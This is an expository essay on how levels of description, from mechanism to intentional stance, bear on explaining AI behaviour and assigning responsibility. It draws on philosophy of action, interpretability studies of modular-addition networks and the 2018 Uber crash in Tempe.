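# Levels of description in explaining AI behaviour and assigning responsibility for it

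## What a level of description is, and what it has to do with responsibility

A level of description is the amount of detail in which a system is described. It determines which differences between the system's states the description mentions. A physicist can describe the gas in a bottle by the position and speed of every particle, or by its temperature and pressure. Both descriptions are true, but temperature and pressure leave out almost everything about the individual particles.

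People describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same variety of ways. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, it has done arithmetic on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It has also followed some procedure for producing text, turned a question into a false statement and, as users often put it, tried to please whoever asked.

These descriptions bear on responsibility because they support different expectations. In both law and ordinary morality, responsibility depends partly on what the people behind a system could have expected from it, and every expectation rests on some description of the system. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether the programmers or the end-users are to blame when an AI system fails at its task. They add that officials already use established procedures to avoid blame, and that an expert system might protect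 them even better.

### One chess program, four descriptions

Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Suppose it moves a knight. The mechanism level covers hardware, the execution of code and, in a neural network, weights and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs). Deep Blue was not a neural network, so at this level the knight move is a long run of instructions in which voltages change in the processors, numbers change in memory, and a code for the move ends up in the output.

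The algorithm level describes the steps and representations a system uses to carry out its task. Deep Blue stored positions as data, generated the moves available to each side, followed the possible lines of play many moves ahead, scored the positions at the end of each line and chose the move whose worst outcome scored best. The function level describes only the relation between inputs and outputs. Deep Blue received a position and returned a legal move, and its moves tended to lead to wins. The intentional level describes a system in terms of goals, beliefs and reasons, whether or not the system really has them. At this level, one could say that Deep Blue wanted to win, believed that a rook was undefended and moved the knight to attack it.

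Deep Blue's programmers could not have entered a good move for every position by hand, because chess has far too many positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that a program that merely stored its makers' choices would also have played no better than they did, and none of them was a world champion. To build a stronger player, the programmers had to give up predicting its particular moves, but they still had good reason to be confident that those moves would steer the game towards a win.

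Predictability depends on how one describes the outcome as well as the system. Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds to predict that it would win a game, but none to predict that it would answer a particular attack in the same game with a bishop move. A complete account at the mechanism level would in principle yield the bishop move, but nobody could work through it. Running a second copy of the program would also yield the move, but only for positions that somebody had thought to try.

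### Marr, Dennett, and Floridi and Sanders

The four levels are based partly on two older schemes. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued in 1982 that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called the computational theory, covers what the register computes (addition) and why that is the right operation. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods does not change the bill, that paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and that a refund cancels a purchase. Marr argued that these expectations define addition. The middle level is the representation and algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying, and the bottom level is the hardware.

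One algorithm can run on very different hardware. A child with a pencil may add by the same steps as the register's transistors, and W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a computer that ran the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability when different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property, and they call each arrangement a realiser of that property. They have long disagreed about how much this implies for explanation.

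Marr held that the three levels are only loosely coupled, so some facts need explaining at only one or two of them. The eye's physical mechanism explains the afterimage that a light bulb leaves. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, has to mention the two possible cubes. Marr also observed that different algorithms for the same task tend to fail in radically different ways when they lack critical information or reach the limits of their performance. Two programs with identical records of correct answers may therefore fail on quite different occasions, and a function-level description based on those records would not reveal the difference.

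A function-level description can still predict some failures. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. At the top level it starts from the training objective, which people understand better than anything inside the network because they define it explicitly. A model trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text than when it is a rare one, even in tasks where frequency should not matter. Tests on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, matched this prediction. The model counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary writing. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time for probable sentences and 13% for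 improbable strings of words. The objective was enough to predict these failures, but it is only evidence about what a model does, since training can also produce behaviour that nobody would have derived from it.

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways that someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves. From the physical stance, the player works from the actual state of the machine and the laws of nature. From the design stance, she assumes that every part functions as designed and traces the program's instructions to find the move they produce. From the intentional stance, she credits the computer with goals and information and predicts that it will make the most rational move given both.

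Design-stance predictions fail when something breaks. Intentional predictions also fail then, as well as when the design is poor or the player making the prediction is not good enough to find the best move herself. Deep Blue's programmers faced this last problem. They could ascribe the goal of winning to the machine and expect it to win, but they could not say how it would win. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance.

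He also held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 shows how much this claim depends on what counts as a malfunction. The model malfunctioned as a counter of letters, although it did roughly what its training favoured as a predictor of text. Nobody had to inspect its hardware or weights to expect the error.

Dennett declined to say whether the chess computer really has beliefs. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system helps to explain and predict it. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and the same person may take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. An opponent can refuse to treat the computer as having goals and, in Dennett's phrase, "accept its checkmates".

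Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, give the most general and exact account of the three. They define an observable as a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of the feature it stands for. A level of abstraction is any finite, non-empty set of observables. A driver needs one observable for a traffic light, its colour, which can be red, amber or green. Its builder needs the light's wavelength, w. A rule connects the two levels: the colour is red exactly when w lies between a lower limit λ and an upper limit λ′, and similarly for amber and green. The wavelength determines the colour, but each colour covers a range of wavelengths, so colour is the coarser description.

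A coarser description can make prediction harder. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching chess through a screen that shows which pieces stand on each file (the columns running from player to player) but hides the ranks (the rows). A rook that moves along its file appears to stand still, a rook that moves sideways looks just like a bishop, and captures seem to happen by chance. The game has strict rules but looks almost random, because the chosen observables leave out information the rules depend on. Describing play in terms of winning is just as coarse, but it keeps the feature that Deep Blue's search was built around.

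The schemes differ in how many levels there are and where to draw them. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had listed four, separating the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware that realises them. Dennett's design stance covers several levels, since a designer may take strategy-generators, multipliers or transistors as the smallest working parts. Floridi and Sanders leave the number open, and their levels need not be ordered from coarse to fine. For example, a wine taster's list of observables (colour, acidity, fruit) is neither finer nor coarser than a buyer's (maker, region, price). Each row of the table below would be one possible choice of observables in their scheme.

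| Level | Marr | Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Hardware implementation | Physical stance, or design stance for code and working circuits |
| Algorithm | Representation and algorithm | Design stance |
| Function | Computational theory | Design stance |
| Intentional | No separate level, though the computational theory includes the goal of the computation | Intentional stance |

They also disagree about what a level belongs to. Floridi and Sanders complain that Marr and Dennett treat certain levels as the right ones for explanation without defending the assumptions about the system's real structure behind that choice. The complaint fits Marr better than the Dennett of 1971, who said that a stance is relative to somebody's purposes. But it still applies when people argue over whether a program is an agent. Floridi and Sanders observe that learning software looks adaptive to a customer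 who sees only how it responds to its surroundings, but looks like plain rule-following to somebody who reads the code. Neither observer is wrong about the software, and they will keep disagreeing until each says which observables they are using.

### Level and scope

Questions of responsibility require separating a description's scope from its granularity, or level, though Floridi and Sanders write of the "scope or granularity" of a model as if the two were one thing. Scope is how much a description covers: the chess program alone, the program with its tools and the engineer who moves the pieces for it, or the whole company that entered it in the match. An investigator can change the scope without changing the level, by tracing instructions through one processor and then through every computer the company owns. She can also change the level while still describing the same program, by first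 reading its code and then asking what it was trying to do.

A description of a model alone, at any level, includes nobody who could owe compensation or deserve blame, so assigning responsibility requires widening the scope to include people. Sileno and Zurek (2023), in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, give the case of an owner who trains a dog to attack trespassers. The gate is open by accident, and the dog gets out and kills someone. Although the dog's actions are part of the causal chain, Sileno and Zurek hold the owner fully liable, and studying the dog more closely would not have revealed the owner's liability.

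### One act under several descriptions

Philosophers of action had met a similar problem in human conduct. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who moves a pump handle up and down. In doing so he pumps water, fills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. On her view he performs one act with many true descriptions, and an agent may know what he is doing under some descriptions but not others. An act is intentional under a description if the question "Why?", meant as a request for the agent's reasons, applies to it under that description. The question does not apply if the agent did not know he was doing what the description says.

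In Anscombe's next version of the case, the man knows that the water is poisonous but says that he did not care about that and was only doing his job of pumping. By her test, this answer does not make the poisoning intentional, although he knew about it. He would therefore be responsible for it under a rule that requires only knowledge, but not under one that requires intention. She does not take his word as final, though, and asks whether a man can determine what his intentions are merely by stating them.

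Donald Davidson built a general theory on the same idea. In his best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. These are three descriptions of one action, which is intentional only under the first two. Joel Feinberg coined the term "accordion effect" for the way we can extend a description of an act to include its effects.

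Critics object to the claim that there is only one action here. Suppose one person poisons another, who dies a week later. If the poisoning and the killing are the same act, the killing seems to have happened before anyone was dead. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, admits that his first answer was wrong and offers another. *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, which defends his view, discusses a grammatical version of the problem. John Wilkes Booth pulled the trigger with his finger but did not shoot Lincoln with his finger, so the pulling and the shooting appear to be different events. Anscombe rejected Davidson's idea that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. As *Anscombe's Critique of Chisholm's Theory of Agency* recounts, she feared that it would make tripping over the edge of a carpet an action, since the trip is part of an intentional walk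 across the room. These disputes matter less for responsibility than they might seem to, because whether Booth performed one act or two, a legal rule identifies what he did by a description, and somebody has to decide whether the description fits.

In a stock example, Brutus stabbed Caesar, killed him and murdered him. Sileno and Zurek, who take the example from the computer scientist John Sowa, read the three verbs as describing the behaviour, the outcome and the purpose. Moving from "stabbed" to "killed" widens the scope to include Caesar's death. Moving from "killed" to "murdered" adds a state of mind, which takes the description to the intentional level. The law uses these differences, since an offence of wounding does not require a death and a murder charge fails without the required state of mind. How the victim is described also matters. *Executions, Motivations, and Accomplishments*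 (Israel, Perry and Tutiya, 1993) gives a version in which Brutus means to stab the man to his left and knows that this man is Caesar. Oedipus did not know that the man he struck was his father, so with the same blow he struck a man intentionally and, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, struck his father unintentionally.

### Responsibility and foreseeability

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about AI often switch between them. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it, as a loose roof tile can contribute to an injury. A person is morally responsible if she is a fit target for blame or praise. Someone is legally responsible if a legal rule imposes a consequence on them, such as a punishment or a duty to pay compensation. Legal responsibility does not always depend on blame. Some rules make a manufacturer pay for harm caused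 by a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was.

Moral responsibility has two standard conditions. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what she was doing and its likely effects. The control condition requires that she had enough power over her conduct and its effects to prevent the outcome. Sileno and Zurek require any moral agent to have both foresight and control, and add the ability to judge outcomes by some standard of good and bad. The argument from Oedipus applies directly to the knowledge condition, because a person knows what she is doing only under some descriptions. Whether she meets the condition depends on whether those include the description that matters.

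Sileno and Zurek also divide responsibility along the lines of their reading of Brutus. Operational responsibility concerns how someone carries out an act, tactical responsibility concerns its outcome, and strategic responsibility concerns the policy behind it. They accept that machines can bear the lower kinds but argue that humans always bear responsibility at least for policy. This conflicts with the claim that there can be responsibility gaps, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions of responsibility for it. The example of Deep Blue makes such gaps look less inevitable, because a programmer who cannot foresee a move may still foresee the kind of result that the moves will bring.

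Foreseeability is the legal counterpart of that thought. An outcome is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the actor's position should have anticipated one of the relevant type. Neither what the actor anticipated nor what an ideal physicist could have worked out settles the matter. The actor's position counts because people have access to different descriptions. A company that trains language models can be expected to know how the training objective shapes their errors, while a shopkeeper who rents a chatbot perhaps cannot. The relevant type, or type of harm, is the general description a court uses to compare the actual injury with the risks the actor should have anticipated. The dog's owner needed to foresee only an attack on somebody, not the victim's name or the day the gate stood open. How general that description may be is contested in negligence law.

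Any case of harm by an AI system raises three questions about a description of what the system did. Is the description true? What does it let people predict, and which people? Does the rule of responsibility that applies to the case refer to it? Answering one question doesn't settle the others. Suppose that a chess player in a tournament secretly takes her moves from a program on her phone. It is true that the program searched a tree of positions, but knowing this would hardly help her opponent predict the moves. Assuming that the program was trying to win would help him, whether or not it is true. The rule against outside help refers to neither description, since it forbids getting moves from anyone or anything else.

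## Two neural networks that add the same numbers by different methods

Marr expected two algorithms for the same task to fail in different ways. This is hard to check on a large AI system, because researchers rarely know which algorithm it uses. They can check it on small neural networks that do modular addition. The sum a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 9 + 5 modulo 12 is 2, as on a 12-hour clock. There are only p × p possible pairs of inputs, so an experimenter can test a network on all of them.

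In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm that such networks learn. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), they trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind chatbots, to add modulo 113. Networks of this kind had puzzled researchers because of a phenomenon called grokking, in which they answer their training examples correctly early on, fail on the rest of the addition table for a long time, and then quite suddenly get the rest right too.

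The algorithm treats addition as rotation. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle and combines the two angles using the trigonometric identities for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y). It then scores every possible answer, giving the highest score to the one whose angle matches the combined angle. It does this at several frequencies, each of which arranges the numbers on a circle with a different spacing between neighbouring numbers. Nanda and colleagues found the method by analysing the weights and activations. They confirmed it by ablation, which means deleting part of a network's internal signal to see how its behaviour changes.

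The algorithm also helped to explain grokking. During training the network first memorised its examples, then built up the machinery for rotation, and finally lost the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the network as having two circuits (parts of a network that do a recognisable job), one that memorises and one that generalises. Someone who watched only the network's performance on unseen sums would see a sudden jump, but the measurements inside the network changed gradually, and the parts responsible for the jump existed before it.

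### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always learn this algorithm. They trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 59, standard one-layer transformers and otherwise identical networks in which they held attention constant. Attention is the mechanism that adjusts how much each input contributes to the next step. Both kinds learned the whole addition table and arranged the numbers on circles.

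The standard network used the method that Nanda's group had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. On a 12-hour clock face, each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, or a full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°.

The network with constant attention used a different method, the Pizza. It takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two points. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction 210°, at a distance of 0.5 from the centre of a circle with radius 1. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, which is again the position of 2. The doubling matters because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 11 and 3 also make 2, but their midpoint lies in the direction 30°, opposite 210°. Doubling 30° also gives 60°. All the pairs that make 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre. The region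 closer to that line than to any other answer's line forms two opposite slices of the pizza.

The Clock has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a network can easily produce with ReLU, a standard operation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues work out, the network doubles the angle using the approximation that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. On 9 + 5 this gives about 63° instead of 60°, which is still much closer to 2 than to 1 or 3.

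The Pizza method cannot add two numbers that lie opposite each other on the clock face, but the Clock method can. The midpoint of 9 and 3, for example, is the centre, which has no direction to double. The same is true of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8. These three pairs have different sums (0, 8 and 10) but the same midpoint, so the midpoint doesn't determine the sum. The Clock adds the angles for 9 and 3, which are 270° and 90°, to get a full turn, which is 0.

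The formulas for the scores show the same thing. Let w be the angle that one step takes up on a given circle. The score for a candidate answer c is then

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when the two numbers are equal, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 9 and 3. When it is 0, every candidate gets the same score.

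Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the methods apart in trained networks. In the network with constant attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs. When they isolated each of the network's three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also measured how similarly the scores responded to small changes in each of the two inputs' stored vectors, since the responses would be alike in a network using the Pizza method. The similarity was 99% in this network and 33% in the standard one.

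None of the 59 numbers has an exact opposite on the circle, but the midpoint of two nearly opposite numbers is so close to the centre that a little noise can spoil the answer. Using several circles helps. Two numbers that differ by 10 are about 183° apart on the circle where each step covers 3 of the 59 places, but only 43° apart on the circle where each step covers 17. The network's accuracy was 99.7% with its three main circles together and fell to 32.8% with only one.

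Each main circle also had a second circle that covered its weak spot. On a clock face, this helper circle would space the hours 60° apart, so that opposite numbers land on the same point. Both 1 and 7 land at 60°, and the opposite point, 240°, is where their sum, 8, sits on the ordinary face. With all six circles, the network got every sum right. But the helpers had little influence on the finished network and got only 16.7% of sums right on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the helpers form early in training to make up for the main circles' errors and matter less as training goes on.

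Which method a network learned depended on its design. When the experimenters varied the strength of attention from none to normal, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks may combine the two. Many used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. But *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circles as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, so the low figures may partly reflect a strict definition of a circle and the wide range of designs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found periodic patterns and the same trigonometric identities in a quite different system, an image generator that does modular addition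 with pictures of numbers.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

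On their account, the networks do something similar with less exact clues. A typical neuron's activity rises and falls as a wave around the circle, so the neuron is active for a band of related answers rather than an exact list. Neurons at other frequencies are active for other bands, and the correct answer is the one where the bands reinforce each other most. This works even for a prime number such as 59, which can't be split into the smaller factors that the original theorem requires.

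McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. When they replaced the neurons with the waves that fitted them best, the networks stayed accurate over a wide range of training conditions. The later layers of deep transformers required more complicated waves than the basic model allows. The theory also implies that a network needs only a few frequencies, and that this number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. They found this growth in Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks.

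They call their result an algorithm, but in an appendix they place it at Marr's computational level. It fits neither description exactly, because it partly describes how the network adds but leaves out the steps that distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. In Floridi and Sanders's scheme it would be one more level.

The difference between the Clock and the Pizza may also be smaller than it looked in 2023. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) examined the trained networks that Zhong's group had released and found the same flat disc of internal states in both, which nobody had previously reported in a Clock. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, looked quite different. However, the final scores of the original Clock and Pizza still depend on the inputs in different ways, so the two may fail differently even though their internal states are similar halfway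 through the computation.

The choice of observables can also hide an algorithm altogether. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use a messy mixture of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a form of analysis suited to addition. An analysis suited to multiplication shows that the networks use logarithms to convert the problem into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5.

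### What philosophers have concluded from multiple realisability

Hilary Putnam made multiple realisability a central topic in the philosophy of mind with *Psychological Predicates* (1967). He argued against the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If that view were true of pain, a mammal, a reptile and an octopus would have to share one physical-chemical state whenever they were in pain, which he thought very unlikely. He proposed that pain is a functional state, which different bodies can realise differently.

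He later gave a simpler example about explanation. A square peg fits through a square hole but not through a round hole of the same width, because the peg is rigid and the wrong shape for the round hole. A list of the positions of the peg's atoms would obscure that explanation with detail, and would apply only to this peg.

Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, paper or entries in a ledger, which do not form a single kind in physics. Fodor concluded that economics and psychology are autonomous, meaning that their laws need not be replaced by laws stated in the terms of physics. Similarly, "it adds modulo 12" explains why a network answers 2 when it receives 9 and 5, and does so equally well for the Clock and the Pizza.

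Jaegwon Kim used the same facts against autonomy in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the jade that geologists had tested were jadeite, they would have learned nothing about nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term for a scientific law. Kim argued that the same would be true of "pain" if the physical states that realise it were really so different. Psychologists should then expect separate laws for each kind of state, which they could reduce to physical laws one kind at a time. Fodor replied in 1997 that the sciences plainly do find regularities that hold across very different mechanisms, even if nobody can explain why.

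Modular addition offers some support to both. Someone who had tested only Pizzas might conclude that networks that add modulo 59 give weak scores to nearly opposite numbers, and would be wrong about Clocks, as Kim would expect. But the slow growth in the number of frequencies holds for Clocks and Pizzas, and it isn't part of what it means to add. Kim could answer that we should expect this if the two networks share an algorithm, because they would then be the same kind of realiser.

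In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that philosophers have been too quick to count differences as multiple realization. Shapiro had earlier pointed out that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design differ in material but pull the cork in the same way, whereas one with two levers and one that a waiter pulls by hand work differently. For multiple realization, Polger and Shapiro require that two things belong to the same kind under one classification and to different kinds under another. The features that separate them in the second must be among those that group them together in the first, and the difference must be more than ordinary variation within the shared kind.

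Two Clocks that use different frequencies probably fail this test. A Clock and a Pizza seem to pass, since multiplying and taking midpoints are both ways of doing the addition itself. But if McCracken's group is right, someone could call the difference ordinary variation within one algorithm. The test requires a classification of algorithms but includes no standard for how fine it should be.

### Causal abstraction

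This dispute assumes that researchers can tell which algorithm a network implements. They cannot tell from correct answers alone, because every algorithm for the task gives the same ones. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which an experimenter interferes with the network's intermediate steps and observes what happens.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it with causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing the value of each, and an intervention overrides one or more of those rules, for example by fixing a variable at 1. Let L be the low-level system and H the high-level algorithm. One function, τ, translates states of L into states of H, and another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The two models match if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

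τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

The experimenter gets the same result whether she intervenes on the network and translates the outcome, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm.

Their example is a task psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched. One algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁), then whether the second pair matches (B₂), and then whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

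Suppose a network codes the second pair of pictures as numbers x₃ and x₄ and has two neurons for comparing them. One neuron computes x₃ − x₄ and the other x₄ − x₃, and each turns a negative result into zero. The neurons' values are equal only when the pictures match, so τ translates equal values as B₂ = 1 and unequal values as B₂ = 0. An experimenter shows the network a matching pair followed by a mismatched one, for which the correct answer is "no", and then gives the two neurons the values they would have for a matching pair. In the algorithm, changing B₂ from 0 to 1 changes the answer to "yes", so the network's answer should change too. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

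In trained networks, an algorithm's variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. Geiger and other colleagues could not find such groups in a network that had learned this task, but they did find a match after rotating the space of activations so that each variable corresponded to a mixture of neurons. A rotation is a linear transformation, one of the simplest kinds of translation. The main dispute about the test is now how much more complicated a translation can be before the match becomes meaningless.

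### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether current standards single out one explanation. They trained a network on XOR, a logical function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "either but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively.

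The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part. They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms and looking for places in the network where interventions had the effects expected from each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Unlike accounts of a chess program's mechanism and its function, these explanations are rivals, because they describe the same behaviour in the same amount of detail but differ on the steps or where those steps happen.

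When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. These are still toy systems, and they accept that large language models could be different, but they want to see that demonstrated. Having many valid explanations is less of a problem for the comparison between the Clock and the Pizza, because the two algorithms make different predictions about the scores and the measurements favour one of them. The measurements rule out the other, but they don't rule out algorithms that nobody has tried.

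*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can match any network perfectly to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In the paper's experiments, networks with random weights reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on the task with two pairs. Untrained language models reached 100% on a task that requires working out who received something in a sentence. An untrained model has not learned to do this, so a perfect score can't show that it uses the algorithm. Restricting the test to linear translations avoids the problem, but there is growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear test would miss.

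One reply is that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If several accounts of a network all allow engineers to predict and control it, the engineers may not need to choose between them as long as the predictions keep matching. But predictions that have matched on every input so far may differ for a new input or a damaged network, which is where a developer most needs a prediction.

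Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's theorem but deny that it ruins the test. They describe a circuit that works out whether the first pair of pictures matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four pictures at once. It has no step for the second pair. A translation can still recover B₂, because the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two results are equal. Many people would say this circuit does not really follow the three-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues say the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translation shows how to control the circuit, but that this explains very little.

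In their view, such a claim is explanatory because it predicts new cases. A child who really compares each pair should be able to do the task with arrows instead of faces, as long as she can tell up from down. They cite an experiment in which a language model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers. Variables that researchers had located with linear translations helped predict how the model would do on variants of the task, such as prices in a different currency. A mapping built to fit one set of inputs does not help predict new cases.

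This is the best of the replies, but it makes the claim "the network implements this algorithm" so easy to satisfy that a developer learns little from knowing it is true. She has to ask how the researchers found the match and whether it held on inputs they had not used to find it.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare two networks without naming the algorithm either one uses. They make altered versions of each network that should work in the same way as the original. If the altered versions of one network are no closer to their original than to the other network, the two probably share an interpretation. They tried this on six hand-built solutions for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting methods scored 0.43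 against each other on average but only 0.01 against the counting methods. Sun and Toneva still hold that what counts as an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so their score can show that two networks are similar, but not whether they are similar enough to share an interpretation.

### What a developer can foresee from the function

A developer could put one of these networks into a product knowing only that it adds modulo 59. She could test all 3,481 possible sums. If the network passed, she could predict every answer it would give in normal use, and learning whether it is a Clock or a Pizza would not improve her predictions.

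Suppose the company then shrinks the network to fit a cheaper chip, and only one circle survives. She can foresee that a smaller network may make mistakes, but she cannot tell from the function which sums will go wrong. If she knows that the network is a Pizza, she can expect the errors to depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza with one circle got every sum wrong when the numbers differed by certain amounts, while the accuracy of a Clock did not depend on the difference. A rule based on whether she could foresee wrong answers would therefore treat her differently from a rule based on whether she could foresee wrong answers for opposite numbers.

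The developer could test the smaller network on all 3,481 sums again. Systems with too many possible inputs can't be tested this way, and many different algorithms could do well on the same sample, just as equally accurate credit models can disagree about particular applicants. For those systems, it matters how much of the output she records. The complete Pizza gave the right answer to every sum, but its score for the right answer was lower when the numbers were nearly opposite. A developer could have noticed this from the scores without knowing anything about circles or midpoints, but not from the answers alone.

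## The 2018 Tempe crash and the question of which level names the cause

A self-driving car may meet far more kinds of scenes than its maker can test. Uber's test cars had driven one route through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, this was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle.

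Most of the known facts come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

### The last six seconds

The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted where the object would go. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software based each prediction on the object's earlier positions and on a goal assigned to its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was assigned the goal of driving along that lane. In effect, the engineers had programmed a crude version of Dennett's intentional stance towards other road users. An object labelled "other" was assigned no goal,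 so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
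| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put Herzberg in the car's path, although she was walking across the road towards it. The software then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to do so.

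Two features of the design combined to produce these errors. Each time the software changed her label, it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road, and when a label lasted, it assigned her the wrong goal. Once the "vehicle" label had lasted 0.3 seconds, for example, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, so a steady label would probably have helped only if it had been correct.

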